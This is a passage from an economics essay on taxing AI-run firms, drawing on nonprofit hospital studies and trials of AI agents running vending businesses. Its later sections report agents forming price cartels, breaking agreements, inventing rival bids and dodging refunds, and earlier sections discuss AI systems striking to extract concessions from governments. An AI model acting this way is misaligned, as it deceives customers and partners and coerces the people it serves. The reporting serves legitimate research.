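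Davidson also expects income from AI to go mainly to people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stay above that level, governments can tax away more than half. He proposes the tax only for AI systems that earn more than they need. A system that earned just enough to keep running could not pay half its wages in tax and produce as much as before.

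Kulveit replied in the comments that investment income and redistributed taxes both depend on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the money, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since they already rely on it completely. Another commenter answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies even if the state protects property as well as before.

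They also disagreed about whether people in high office would keep real power. Kulveit's example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say over them. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If the commenter is right, presidents and ministers would notice if AI systems were displacing them, and would have a chance to resist. But if officials already depended on the systems, they might notice and still be unable to switch them off.

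### Who gains if the state can tax freely

If AI-run firms do not respond to returns, a government can raise their taxes without the loss of 30 that responsive firms would cause. A reformer who has had to leave investors a decent return could take nearly all the surplus and spend it on pensions, schools or lower taxes for everyone else. The only remaining loss would be any growth the firms would have financed with that money.

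Even so, the tax may be difficult to collect. According to Irwin and colleagues, multinational AI companies can avoid tax by transferring ownership of their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A company with profits of 40 owes 20 at a 50 per cent tax. If it records 30 in an affiliate that pays no tax, it owes only 5. Output stays at 100, so the government loses revenue without any return response. A commenter on Davidson's notes expected machine income to be about as hard to tax as corporate income, because AI systems could combine into complicated legal structures and blur the line between consumption and investment.

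Irwin and colleagues would avoid much of this with a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that a model processes, collected where the customer uses the model. On final sales of 100, a 10 per cent surcharge raises 10 wherever the company records its profits. But if the company passes the surcharge on to customers, they may buy less, and output could fall even though no producer has withheld any. Irwin and colleagues leave the size of these effects to future research.

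Freedom to tax also does not guarantee that the public benefits. Carvalho fears that elites who no longer need a large, educated population will undo reforms such as public education and see no reason to support a basic income for people who lose their jobs. In Emerson's terms, the state becomes less dependent on citizens while citizens become more dependent on the state. For example, if a household that pays 20 a year in tax stops paying, the state loses 20. If the household later has no work and lives on a public payment of 50, the state saves 50 by ending the payment.

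Elections can still protect such a household, because people do not lose their votes when they stop paying tax. As long as votes decide who governs, a majority can demand a share of the AI revenue, and officials can no longer answer that investors would leave. Greater freedom to tax would therefore help the public most in countries where citizens' political power does not depend on their economic value.

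Davidson suggests making people less dependent on yearly payments by using AI taxes to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. This would bring back the investing owner, because the capital would belong to citizens and their fund managers could move it abroad. A later tax on AI profits could set off a return response, so the government would again have to worry about investors, who would now include all of its voters.

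### When an AI system makes demands

A return response can happen without anyone making a demand of the government. By contrast, if an AI system told a government that it would stop working unless the government changed a policy, it would be going on strike. The closest human parallel is the capital strike that Young and colleagues describe.

Carvalho opens his essay with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a 100-year lease on Ohio, and threatens to give its knowledge to China if the government refuses. Later it provides a plan to pay off the national debt and warns that the economy will collapse unless officials follow every instruction exactly. The officials deviate from the plan, and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which had expected this,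 demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue.

The yogurt's first demand has force because it could take its knowledge elsewhere, as an investor can take money elsewhere, although an investor doesn't need to announce it. By the time of the rescue, the yogurt no longer has to mention China. It can exert pressure by doing nothing, because the country cannot recover without its help.

An indispensable system could demand far more than investors usually obtain. In the opening example, the economy loses 30 when the government raises taxes on responsive firms. If a government faced a strike by the AI systems and could neither take them over nor force them to work, it would lose less by paying them any amount up to 90 a year than by going without them. A backup that kept output at 60 would lower that limit to 40. But a government might tax its AI systems for years without any reaction,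 conclude that it had nothing to fear from them, and let the backup decay.

Whether officials should believe an AI system's threat to stop production depends on the system's objective. A system set to provide a fixed service fails at its task as soon as it stops, so officials might reasonably refuse to give in. A system that maximises its own output over many years could gain from a short strike. If it produces 90 units a year, it loses 7.5 units by stopping for a month. If the strike wins it permission to produce 10 more units each year, it makes up the loss in nine months. The concession that would end the strike may have little to do with profits, in which case a tax cut would not settle the dispute.

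A government can negotiate with a single AI system that goes on strike, because the system could promise to resume work as soon as it got its way. When business confidence falls, nobody can promise that investment will return, because thousands of owners decide separately. But a government that gave in to the AI system would show that threats succeed, so it might accept heavy losses in one strike to discourage the next.

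Carvalho thinks the yogurt is better understood as the human elite that will control AI. He expects that AI companies will be able to launch "the equivalent of national strikes" by denying whole countries access to critical applications. Shareholders would restrain such a company if a strike cost it many sales. But a strike against a small country might put only 1 per cent of the company's sales at risk, while a country as dependent as the one in the opening example would risk 90 per cent of its output.

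## Evidence from organisations that have no profit-taking owner

Nobody has yet observed how a country full of AI-run firms responds to a tax, so this section uses evidence from the many organisations that already work without an owner who takes the profits. Economists have measured how some of them behave when their income changes, which helps to settle whether a return response needs somebody with a claim to the profits.

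An organisation with no profit-taking owner might invest less because it now expects less from a project, as an owner would, or because it has less money to spend. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, so the most useful studies are those in which only one of them changed.

### Hospitals and a new payment

*Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* (Liew and Murphy, 2024) puts the nonprofit share of American hospitals at about 80 per cent. A nonprofit hospital may earn a profit, but it must keep the money and use it for its stated purpose. It has no shareholders, and its board members usually choose their own successors, so it is a firm without an owner, although people run it.

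Nonprofit hospitals also pay no tax on their profits, so researchers cannot directly test how they respond to one. The 2017 law cut the federal tax on corporate profits from 35 to 21 per cent, and Liew and Murphy found that for-profit hospitals then increased their investment relative to nonprofits. But the cut gave for-profit hospitals both a better return on new projects and more cash, and the result does not show which of these caused the increase, or how nonprofits would have responded to a profit tax.

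Changes in what the government pays hospitals are more informative. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) studies a programme that paid several billion dollars extra in the 1990s to Californian hospitals that treated many poor patients. A hospital generally qualified once these patients made up a quarter of its caseload.

A hospital just below the threshold had a lot to gain from admitting a few more poor patients. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 patients, 240 of them poor, and would receive a supplement of $500 for each poor patient once it qualified. If it admitted another 14 poor patients, their share would pass 25 per cent and the hospital would collect $127,000, or about $9,000 for each extra admission.

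For-profit and nonprofit hospitals both responded to the extra funding by competing for the more profitable poor patients, many of whom had previously gone to public hospitals. Duggan concluded that managers of private nonprofits are "just as responsive to financial incentives" as managers of for-profit hospitals, and no more altruistic. The extra spending did not improve the health of the poor.

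This is the best evidence that an organisation can respond to expected returns when nobody is allowed to take the profits. It is a limited guide to investment, because admitting a different mix of patients is quicker and easier to reverse than building a new wing. The programme also offered a reward, and an organisation that pursues extra income might not cut back as readily when a tax reduces its income.

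Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals offer different services. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz compared more than 30 services at urban general hospitals between 1988 and 2000, and found that each type of owner specialised according to how profitable the services were. Differences in the owners' objectives explained this pattern better than differences in their access to capital.

The two findings are compatible. A nonprofit can run a trauma centre at a loss for years and still change its admissions in response to a new payment. Structural dependence concerns how organisations respond to such changes, because a government considering a policy wants to know what will change. Horwitz's result is relevant to which services are at risk when money runs short.

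### When only the cash changes

Nonprofit hospitals often own large portfolios of shares and bonds. Gains on these investments give them more money without making a new scanner more useful to patients. Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015), in *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms*, used this to isolate the effect of cash. They examined how hospitals' spending changed after gains and losses on financial assets, using the hospitals' tax filings and the cost reports they file with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

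Hospitals' capital spending rose by 10 cents in the year after each extra dollar of financial income. These gains and losses would not affect investment if a hospital always made every worthwhile investment and could borrow when it needed to. *Handle With Care*, an account of the study from the researchers' own school, the Tuck School of Business, puts the increase at about 30 cents over two years, and the published abstract gives a range of 10 to 28 cents. Much of the money went on large movable equipment, such as scanners.

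Hospitals may spend more after a windfall because they lacked money for good projects, or because their managers and doctors enjoy spending. Adelino and colleagues found more support for the first explanation. Executives' pay and perks did not rise significantly after a windfall. Spending was more sensitive to cash at hospitals that appeared short of funding, but not at those with a reputation for excessive treatment. The response was also about as large as earlier researchers had found for companies with shareholders.

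These hospitals' investment therefore does depend on cash, but much less than that of a firm that invests everything it keeps. A $10 million levy would cut such a firm's investment by $10 million. On these estimates, a hospital that lost $10 million of financial income would cut its capital spending by $1 million in the following year and by perhaps $3 million over two years. It would cover the rest from reserves, borrowing or cuts to other spending.

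The estimate cannot show whether hospitals also react to expected returns. The researchers chose gains on financial assets because these gains are unrelated to what a hospital's own projects will earn.

### What hospitals gave up after 2008

Economists have also studied a larger shock, the stock market crash of 2008. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) examines American nonprofit hospitals that together held $244 billion in net assets in 2007. Their investment returns varied widely in 2008. Among hospitals outside larger groups, a quarter lost at least 7.9 per cent on their investments that year, while another quarter gained 0.5 per cent or more.

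The crash can stand in for a one-off government levy on wealth because it took money away without changing what any treatment would earn. Economists usually expect a profit-maximising hospital to absorb such a loss, because it already charges the most profitable prices and offers the most profitable services. A hospital that had been giving up some profit for its patients' sake could instead recover some of the loss by giving up less.

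Dranove and colleagues compared hospitals with large and small losses from 2003 to 2011, allowing for lasting differences between hospitals and yearly nationwide changes. They checked that the losses had no meaningful relation to local unemployment, which could have directly affected demand for treatment. The table converts their main estimates for independent hospitals into the effect of a loss equal to 10 per cent of a year's operating costs.

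| Outcome | Estimated change | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for patients outside Medicare | Up 1.1% | No |
| The same prices at prestigious hospitals, against their earlier trend | Up about 7% | Borderline |
| Cost per hospital stay | Up 0.2% | No |
| Unpaid care as a share of charges | Down 0.06 percentage points | No |
| Share of three unprofitable services offered | Down 2.5 percentage points | Yes |
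| Share of three profitable services offered | Up 0.6 percentage points | No |

The unprofitable services were trauma care, emergency psychiatry, and treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Among 100 hospitals with a loss of this size, a fall of 2.5 points means seven or eight fewer such services in total. That matters to the patients who relied on them, but it is a small change in the hospitals' total output.

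Only the result for unprofitable services remains statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Taken together, the four main outcomes do not show a statistically clear response by the average hospital. An earlier working paper by Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody also reported that hospitals with large losses delayed buying health information technology. The published article does not include that finding, though it would fit the evidence that investment rises and falls with available cash.

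Most hospitals simply became poorer. At the rate they were recovering by 2011, independent hospitals would have needed nearly 35 years to make up their losses, although the margin of error allows for about eight. A one-off government levy of similar size might therefore have little immediate effect on treatment but cause a long-lasting fall in the hospitals' ability to withstand the next shock.

Other ownerless organisations reacted more strongly than hospitals to investment losses. Dranove and colleagues cite a study of universities in which an endowment loss equal to 10 per cent of the annual budget reduced tenure-track staff by about 3 per cent in the same year and by about a further 6 per cent the year after. Several art museums raised their admission fees. Hospitals may have been steadier because they earn most of their income from treating patients. From 2003 to 2006, their investment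 income was only about 1.7 per cent of operating costs.

Hospitals also react differently to policies that impose costs on them. According to another study that Dranove and colleagues discuss, nonprofits expanded relatively profitable services after California required hospitals to make their buildings safe in earthquakes. An early estimate suggested that, by charging private patients more, Illinois hospitals recovered about half the revenue they lost to cuts in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Later research has found such price rises in some cases but not others. Where they occur, hospitals maintain their output because somebody else pays, and the government may hear about the policy from people with private insurance instead of from hospitals that close.

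Patient care may suffer more under financial stress when a hospital has a profit-taking owner. In the working paper *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues report no significant rise in deaths at financially stressed nonprofit hospitals, while deaths rose at for-profit ones among patients with public insurance or high-risk diagnoses. The for-profit hospitals had cut wages and invested less in medical resources, which helped to explain the difference.

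### Managers, lenders and donors

Nonprofit hospitals have no owner, but some of the people around them still care about profits, most obviously their managers. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found in *Control Without Ownership* that chief executives' pay responds to a hospital's profits, but not to the quality of its care or how much charity care it provides. Their data on internal governance cover 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018.

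An executive whose salary rises with the hospital's profits has a personal reason to pursue them, even though the profits stay in the hospital. This could help explain why the nonprofits in California reacted so much like for-profit hospitals. But pay did not rise with stock market windfalls. Boards may reward executives for running a profitable hospital but not for lucky investment returns.

Managers still face less pressure than they would in a company with shareholders. Lewellen and colleagues compared large nonprofit hospital groups with publicly traded ones. The nonprofit boards had 19.8 members on average, compared with 9.0 at the publicly traded groups, and often included the hospitals' own doctors. The median outside director of a publicly traded group earned $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its shares. Nonprofits have no shares, and their outside directors are usually unpaid.

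Takeovers also put some pressure on nonprofit hospitals, because managers and directors often lose their posts when a nonprofit changes hands. Hospital groups acquire about 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals each year, but the rate for similar nonprofits is about two percentage points lower. A nonprofit with poor finances is half as likely to change hands as a comparable for-profit hospital. State rules account for more than half of the gap in takeovers, since many states require the attorney general to approve the sale of a nonprofit. Where approval is harder to obtain, some struggling nonprofits close instead of being sold.

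Donors do little of what an owner would do at nonprofit hospitals, because donations make up only about 1 per cent of the hospitals' revenue. State attorneys general have a duty to protect charitable assets, but in more than half of the states their offices have fewer than four people to supervise all the state's nonprofits.

Lenders are more important. The Baker Institute's *Nonprofit Hospitals* explains that hospitals need large cash holdings to earn good bond ratings, and that a better rating makes new projects cheaper to finance. Losing reserves can therefore stop a project that the hospital planned to fund by borrowing. For example, a hospital that can borrow at 4 per cent would build a clinic that returns 4.5 per cent a year, but if a weaker rating raised its borrowing rate to 5 per cent, the clinic would no longer cover its interest.

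Fierce Healthcare's *Finicky investment markets threaten nonprofit hospitals' all-important liquidity buffer* reports a warning from the credit-rating agency Fitch that unsteady markets were making it harder for hospitals to secure loans. Among hospitals whose financial year closed early, investment returns averaging 9.8 per cent had added enough income to cover 20 more days of expenses. Lenders watch this figure, so financial markets affect the decisions of a hospital even though it has no shares to trade.

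Nonprofit hospitals can also put their money into securities instead of their own operations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit hospitals are embracing high-risk, high-reward investment portfolios*, publicly traded securities have made up roughly 16 per cent of these hospitals' total assets since 2012. The share held in other securities rose from 6.3 to 9.3 per cent, and these holdings amounted to $99 billion in 2023. A hospital that thinks a new building would earn too little can leave the money in its portfolio, as an ownerless firm trying to increase its net worth would.

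Many nonprofit hospitals save extra income instead of spending it. Discussing Duggan's results, Dranove and colleagues note that private nonprofit hospitals in California added nearly every dollar of a windfall to their assets. Rice University's *Nonprofit hospitals use proceeds to boost cash reserves* (2023) described research showing that nonprofits had built up their cash without providing more charity care. So money can stay out of production even when nobody consumes an organisation's profits.

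A nonprofit hospital that runs out of money may acquire an owner. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2025) notes that nonprofits often convert to for-profit status after long periods of weak finances have used up their assets and left them unable to pay for crucial investments. According to Lewellen and colleagues, Herpfer, Lin and Maturana also found that a for-profit orientation leads hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms and Medicaid patients. A government that put too much financial pressure on ownerless hospitals could therefore end up with hospitals whose owners respond to returns.

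### State-owned firms and the expectation of rescue

California's public hospitals made much less effort than either kind of private hospital to attract the newly profitable patients. When a public hospital received the supplement, the local government that owned it cut its own contribution by about as much, so the hospital's managers gained little. Duggan attributed the difference to the soft budget constraint.

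The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed that idea in his work on centrally planned economies. *The Soft Budget Constraint* defines the problem as one that arises when the government or creditors bail out a firm that appears unprofitable. A manager who expects a rescue has little reason to turn down a bad project or save on materials. Kornai used this to explain why shortages were so common under socialism. Firms that did not fear losses kept demanding more steel, labour and machinery than the economy could supply.

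The state may find it hard to refuse a rescue even if it wants to. In a 1995 model, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin traced the problem to money already spent. Suppose a ministry has put 100 into a plant, and the managers then report that they need another 50. The plant will be worth 70 if it is finished and nothing if it is not. The ministry would never have agreed to pay 150 for something worth 70, but with the first 100 already spent, it gains by paying the other 50. Managers who foresee this can propose such a plant, expecting the ministry to pay for its completion.

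*Government Intervention and Investment Efficiency* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2011) compares state-controlled and private companies listed on the Chinese stock exchanges from 2001 to 2006. It examines how closely investment followed a company's opportunities, which economists commonly judge by comparing the company's market value with the value of its assets. The link was significantly weaker in state-controlled companies than in private ones, and weaker still in state-controlled companies whose managers had political connections.

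State control therefore seems to weaken firms' response to expected returns without removing it. One explanation is a soft budget constraint. Another is that officials wanted these firms to provide jobs or build up particular industries, so the firms were pursuing goals other than returns. Listed companies also have private shareholders, who may have kept the response from weakening further.

If a firm expects a rescue, the government may end up returning a levy to it as a subsidy. For a firm that only just breaks even, a levy of 10 creates a loss of 10, which the treasury then covers. The government also loses the information it would get from a firm that had to cut back when its costs rose.

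Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2004), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint (The Ending)*, conclude that the soft budget constraint can arise in any economic system, not only in planned economies, and discuss its part in banking crises. An AI-run firm with no connection to the state could have one if the country could not do without its output. Its software might learn to treat losses as harmless from a record of past rescues in its data, without understanding politics. Such a firm could also compete for computing power with little regard for the price, and other firms might then face shortages like those Kornai described.

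### Companies that belong to foundations or workers

In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A foundation has no owners. It must reinvest any dividends it receives or spend them on the purposes in its charter, which often also requires it to keep control of the company.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish firms with other firms. The foundation-owned firms replaced their managers less often, had less debt and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

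This makes a foundation look like a patient owner that would be slow to leave after a tax rise. But the comparison does not show how investment changed when expected returns changed, so it cannot establish whether these firms responded to returns, cash or neither. Low debt should make them less dependent on lenders. But many of the larger ones also have outside shareholders, who want profits and can sell if they do not get them. These shareholders' views affect the price at which the company can issue new shares. The foundation therefore removes the threat of a takeover but not all of the pressure from investors.

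Members of worker-managed firms have a claim on the profits, but it is weaker than a shareholder's because in most cooperatives they cannot sell their stake on a market and lose most of its benefits when they leave. In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (2006), Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi used records from 1982 to 1994 to compare worker-managed firms with conventional companies in Italy, which has many of these cooperatives. Wages in the cooperatives were 14 per cent lower on average and fluctuated more, while employment was steadier.

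When business was bad, members of cooperatives tended to take lower pay and keep their jobs. Ward's model, in which a worker-managed firm sheds members when prices rise, would not lead us to expect this. It suggests that a drop in current income mainly reduces pay and has less effect on output. The study provides much less evidence on investment, and a fall in pay over many years could still discourage members from putting money into new equipment.

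A government can tax a cooperative without reducing its output as long as the members accept the loss. Suppose a levy takes 5 from a firm that pays wages of 60. A conventional firm may lay off staff to restore its profit, while a cooperative can cut its members' pay to 55 and keep producing the same amount. But members who could earn 58 elsewhere would have a reason to leave, so the pay they could get elsewhere limits the tax much as an investor's alternatives do.

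### What carries over to an AI-run firm

An AI system that runs an ownerless firm has no salary, so it cannot put its own pay ahead of a service such as a trauma centre or worry about losing its job in a takeover. If Californian nonprofits pursued the new supplement because of their managers' pay, an AI-run firm would respond the same way only if its objective rewarded extra income. The hospital evidence shows that profits can matter to an organisation when nobody may take them out, but not that they will matter to every such organisation.

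The effect of cash on investment is more likely to carry over to AI-run firms, because a firm with no money cannot buy a server, whoever manages it. But the effect could be larger than the estimated 10 to 28 cents on the dollar, which comes from institutions that have built up reserves over decades and can issue bonds. A new company without members, of the kind Bayern describes, might have a few weeks' expenses in the bank and no credit history, so a levy could reduce its investment almost dollar for dollar.

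Lenders could have the same effect in both cases, by making expected returns matter to a firm whose objective does not include them. Lenders might also lead the firm to hoard cash, as hospitals do. A government that wanted ownerless firms to be less sensitive to taxes would therefore have to consider their borrowing as well as their ownership.

Members of a cooperative can protect its output by agreeing to live on less for a year. An AI-run firm cannot do this, because its supplier of computing power expects the full price. The closest it can come is to stop spending its surplus on things it could do without. An AI-run hospital, for example, might close a trauma centre that it runs at a loss. Hospitals gave up unprofitable services of this kind after 2008. If AI-run hospitals did the same, a government could find that total output had hardly changed even though services that vulnerable patients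 rely on had shrunk.

Human managers may also have limited cuts to services in ways that software would not. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have been reluctant to cut unpaid care because several states publish the figures and critics follow them. A board that includes doctors might resist closing a ward for non-financial reasons. An AI system would show such restraint only if its designers had given it a reason to, or if its training had happened to produce one.

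Hospitals are also unusually tied to a place. A Californian hospital can put its savings into foreign shares, but it has to treat its patients in California. An AI-run firm that sells translation or software could move its work to a data centre in another country within days, and make its future investments there. The hospital studies may therefore understate how much an ownerless firm would respond to a tax in one country, at least if its objective gave it a reason to compare locations.

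None of these studies measured an anticipation effect, which in Block's argument is the main restraint on a new government. Dranove and colleagues came closest. Hospitals might have raised prices ahead of Medicaid payment cuts that some states had announced, so they repeated the analysis without those states and obtained similar results. This checked for a possible error in their estimates, but did not test whether the announcements had changed hospitals' behaviour. A state could test that by announcing a lower payment a year before it took effect and watching whether nonprofit hospitals stopped building in the meantime.

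## Evidence from AI agents that run businesses

Hospitals have human managers, so they give only indirect evidence of how software would respond to a policy. Since 2025, researchers have had AI agents run vending machines and small shops, mostly in simulations but sometimes with real goods. None of these trials tested a tax change, but the agents lost money, paid fees and set prices, and their decisions help show whether an AI system running a firm acts on expected returns.

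### A daily fee and a closed business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The paper comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave in business. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 whether or not it sells anything. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and instructs a second agent that does the physical work. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's final net worth, including cash and unsold stock.

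Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844, and GPT-4o averaged $335. Every model had some runs that failed. These were models available in early 2025, and newer ones do much better.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, and it mistook ten days without sales for failure. It sent urgent emails to executives, announced that the business was closing, and stopped trading. When the $2 fee continued, the model, which still had $476, reported the charge to the FBI as theft.

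The closure was a breakdown and not a return response, although it resembles an owner shutting a business to escape a levy. The model closed the business first and objected to the fee afterwards. The fee continued after the closure, so the model gave up its sales and got nothing in return. It had enough money to pay the fee for another 238 days, and a lower fee would not have corrected its mistake about the delivery. An investor would also give up on a business they expected to fail, but the model expected failure because it had misread a delivery date and a rule, not because any policy had changed.

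Other models made the same mistake about deliveries. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half of its starting money.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee, the closest any of these trials came to testing a levy. They ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three fees: $0, $2 and $5. At $5, every run ended before day 100. Without a fee, the model sold no more than at $2 and often got stuck waiting for the next day. In a separate comparison, cutting the starting money from $500 to $100 reduced sales significantly.

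The high fee and the small starting balance both left the model short of cash, so these results fit the view that output can fall when money runs out. They do not show whether the model responds to returns. A drink that adds 65 cents to profit does so at any daily fee, so even a perfect profit-maximiser would have no reason to change its orders while it stayed in business. A levy on each drink or on a share of sales would have been a better test.

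### A shopkeeper that kept selling at a loss

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop for staff in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions called it the owner, told it to make a profit and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking.

The shop lost money. The agent offered metal cubes for less than they cost because it had not checked the price. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. After an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

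An owner watching returns would have raised prices or stopped ordering the items that lost money. This agent did neither consistently, although it was told to make a profit and warned about bankruptcy. A tax on its sales might have had little effect on its behavior until its cash ran out.

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful shop. Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, showed it what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A second agent acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

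The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the AI chief executive started. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thought the required checks had helped far more than the chief executive had, and that the shop may have become profitable despite it.

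A rule can make a firm react to costs even if the model running it has poor commercial judgement. One of the chief executive's rules banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent. If the shop followed that rule strictly, a levy that raised the cost of an item from $10 to $12 would raise its lowest permitted price from $20 to $24. Customers might then buy less, even if nobody had forecast the levy's effect.

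Anthropic suspects that its models' training to be helpful led them to make decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. It also handed the system over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tried to get free goods out of it. According to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent in the newsroom started with $1,000 and went broke ordering things like a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

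### Harder bargaining in 2026

More recent models have been much better at making money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a tougher version of the simulation, which lasts a simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers. Scores are averaged over five runs. The models were told to finish with as much money in the bank as possible, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591.

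Andon Labs also has models compete against each other. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes one such test, published in July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

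This price cut makes sense only if it is based on a forecast of higher sales. The model makes a profit of 65 cents a bottle at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. If the lower price doubles its sales from 50 bottles to 100, its total profit rises from $32.50 to $64.

Claude Opus 5 won a vending machine simulation with an average of $11,182. It invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, by contrast, had given refunds freely.

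So at least some current models act on expected returns when they set prices and negotiate. A model that can work out the gain from undercutting a rival by one cent could probably also work out that a levy had made a drink unprofitable and stop ordering it. However, none of these runs included such a levy, and ordering drinks is a much smaller commitment than building a factory.

Models with similar instructions also pursued profit to very different degrees. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels and made less money than its predecessors, and its testers found no deception. The later Claude Fable 5 was more ruthless. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.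 Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won a competitive round simply by charging less.

A firm could therefore respond differently to a tax after replacing its AI model, even if its ownership and objective stayed the same. A finance ministry that had measured how AI-run firms respond to a tax might have to measure it again after the next software update.

### A shop with a three-year lease

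Andon Labs has also opened a real shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. The agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

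The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop closed for three days in April 2026 because Luna had made mistakes in the staff schedule. The closure was not a response to low expected earnings. Luna had also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. If AI systems are too optimistic, they may respond too little to a tax even when they act on expected returns. Suppose an agent expects an investment to earn 15 per cent before tax when it will really earn 8 per cent, and the money could earn 5 per cent after tax elsewhere. A 50 per cent tax cuts the true return to 4 per cent, so the agent should put the money elsewhere, but it expects 7.5 per cent after tax and invests anyway.

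Someone asked the shop's agent about an outside option, namely why it didn't mine Bitcoin and run the store as a hobby. The agent replied in a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that a real business teaches things that computation alone cannot, such as how to deal with suppliers who stop answering. An investor would probably have compared the returns instead. The answer is weak evidence because the agent was publicly defending its own job of running the shop.

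Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, accepted a loss on one event in exchange for exposure, according to a company profile by Distill Intelligence. Mona may have been investing in future sales, or it may have made a bad deal and used exposure to justify it. Only its later decisions could show which. For instance, if the exposure failed to bring in customers and Mona then turned down similar events, that would suggest it had been investing.

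### Simulated workers who pay tax

Other researchers have simulated taxes directly, but on workers instead of firms. The AI Economist, a project that Stephan Zheng and colleagues began in 2020, trained simulated workers and a tax planner by trial and error. It produced tax schedules that led to higher welfare than fixed alternatives did. Some workers learned to pay less tax by changing when they earned income, although nobody had programmed them to.

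*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. In its main experiments, 100 simulated workers each choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Another model sets the tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Each tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives the workers time to adjust before the rates change.

The workers finished adjusting to a change in tax rates within about 120 steps. The planner's policy moved roughly 15 per cent of workers into lower after-tax income brackets, while the distribution of pre-tax income stayed stable. Karten and colleagues also say that total work held up, though they do not quantify how much hours fall when the tax rises. In one comparison, the planner set lower rates than a standard economic formula would, which preserved more work and redistributed less.

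It would be a mistake to treat these workers as stand-ins for AI-run firms, because their reason to respond to a tax is part of the set-up. In the simpler version, a worker's score is

(*y*^(1−*η*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *η*) − *ψ* × *l*^*δ*

where *y* is income after tax, including the worker's share of the revenue, and *l* is hours worked. The first part rewards income, with *η* setting how quickly extra income loses its value. The second part is the burden of work, and *ψ* and *δ* set how fast it grows.

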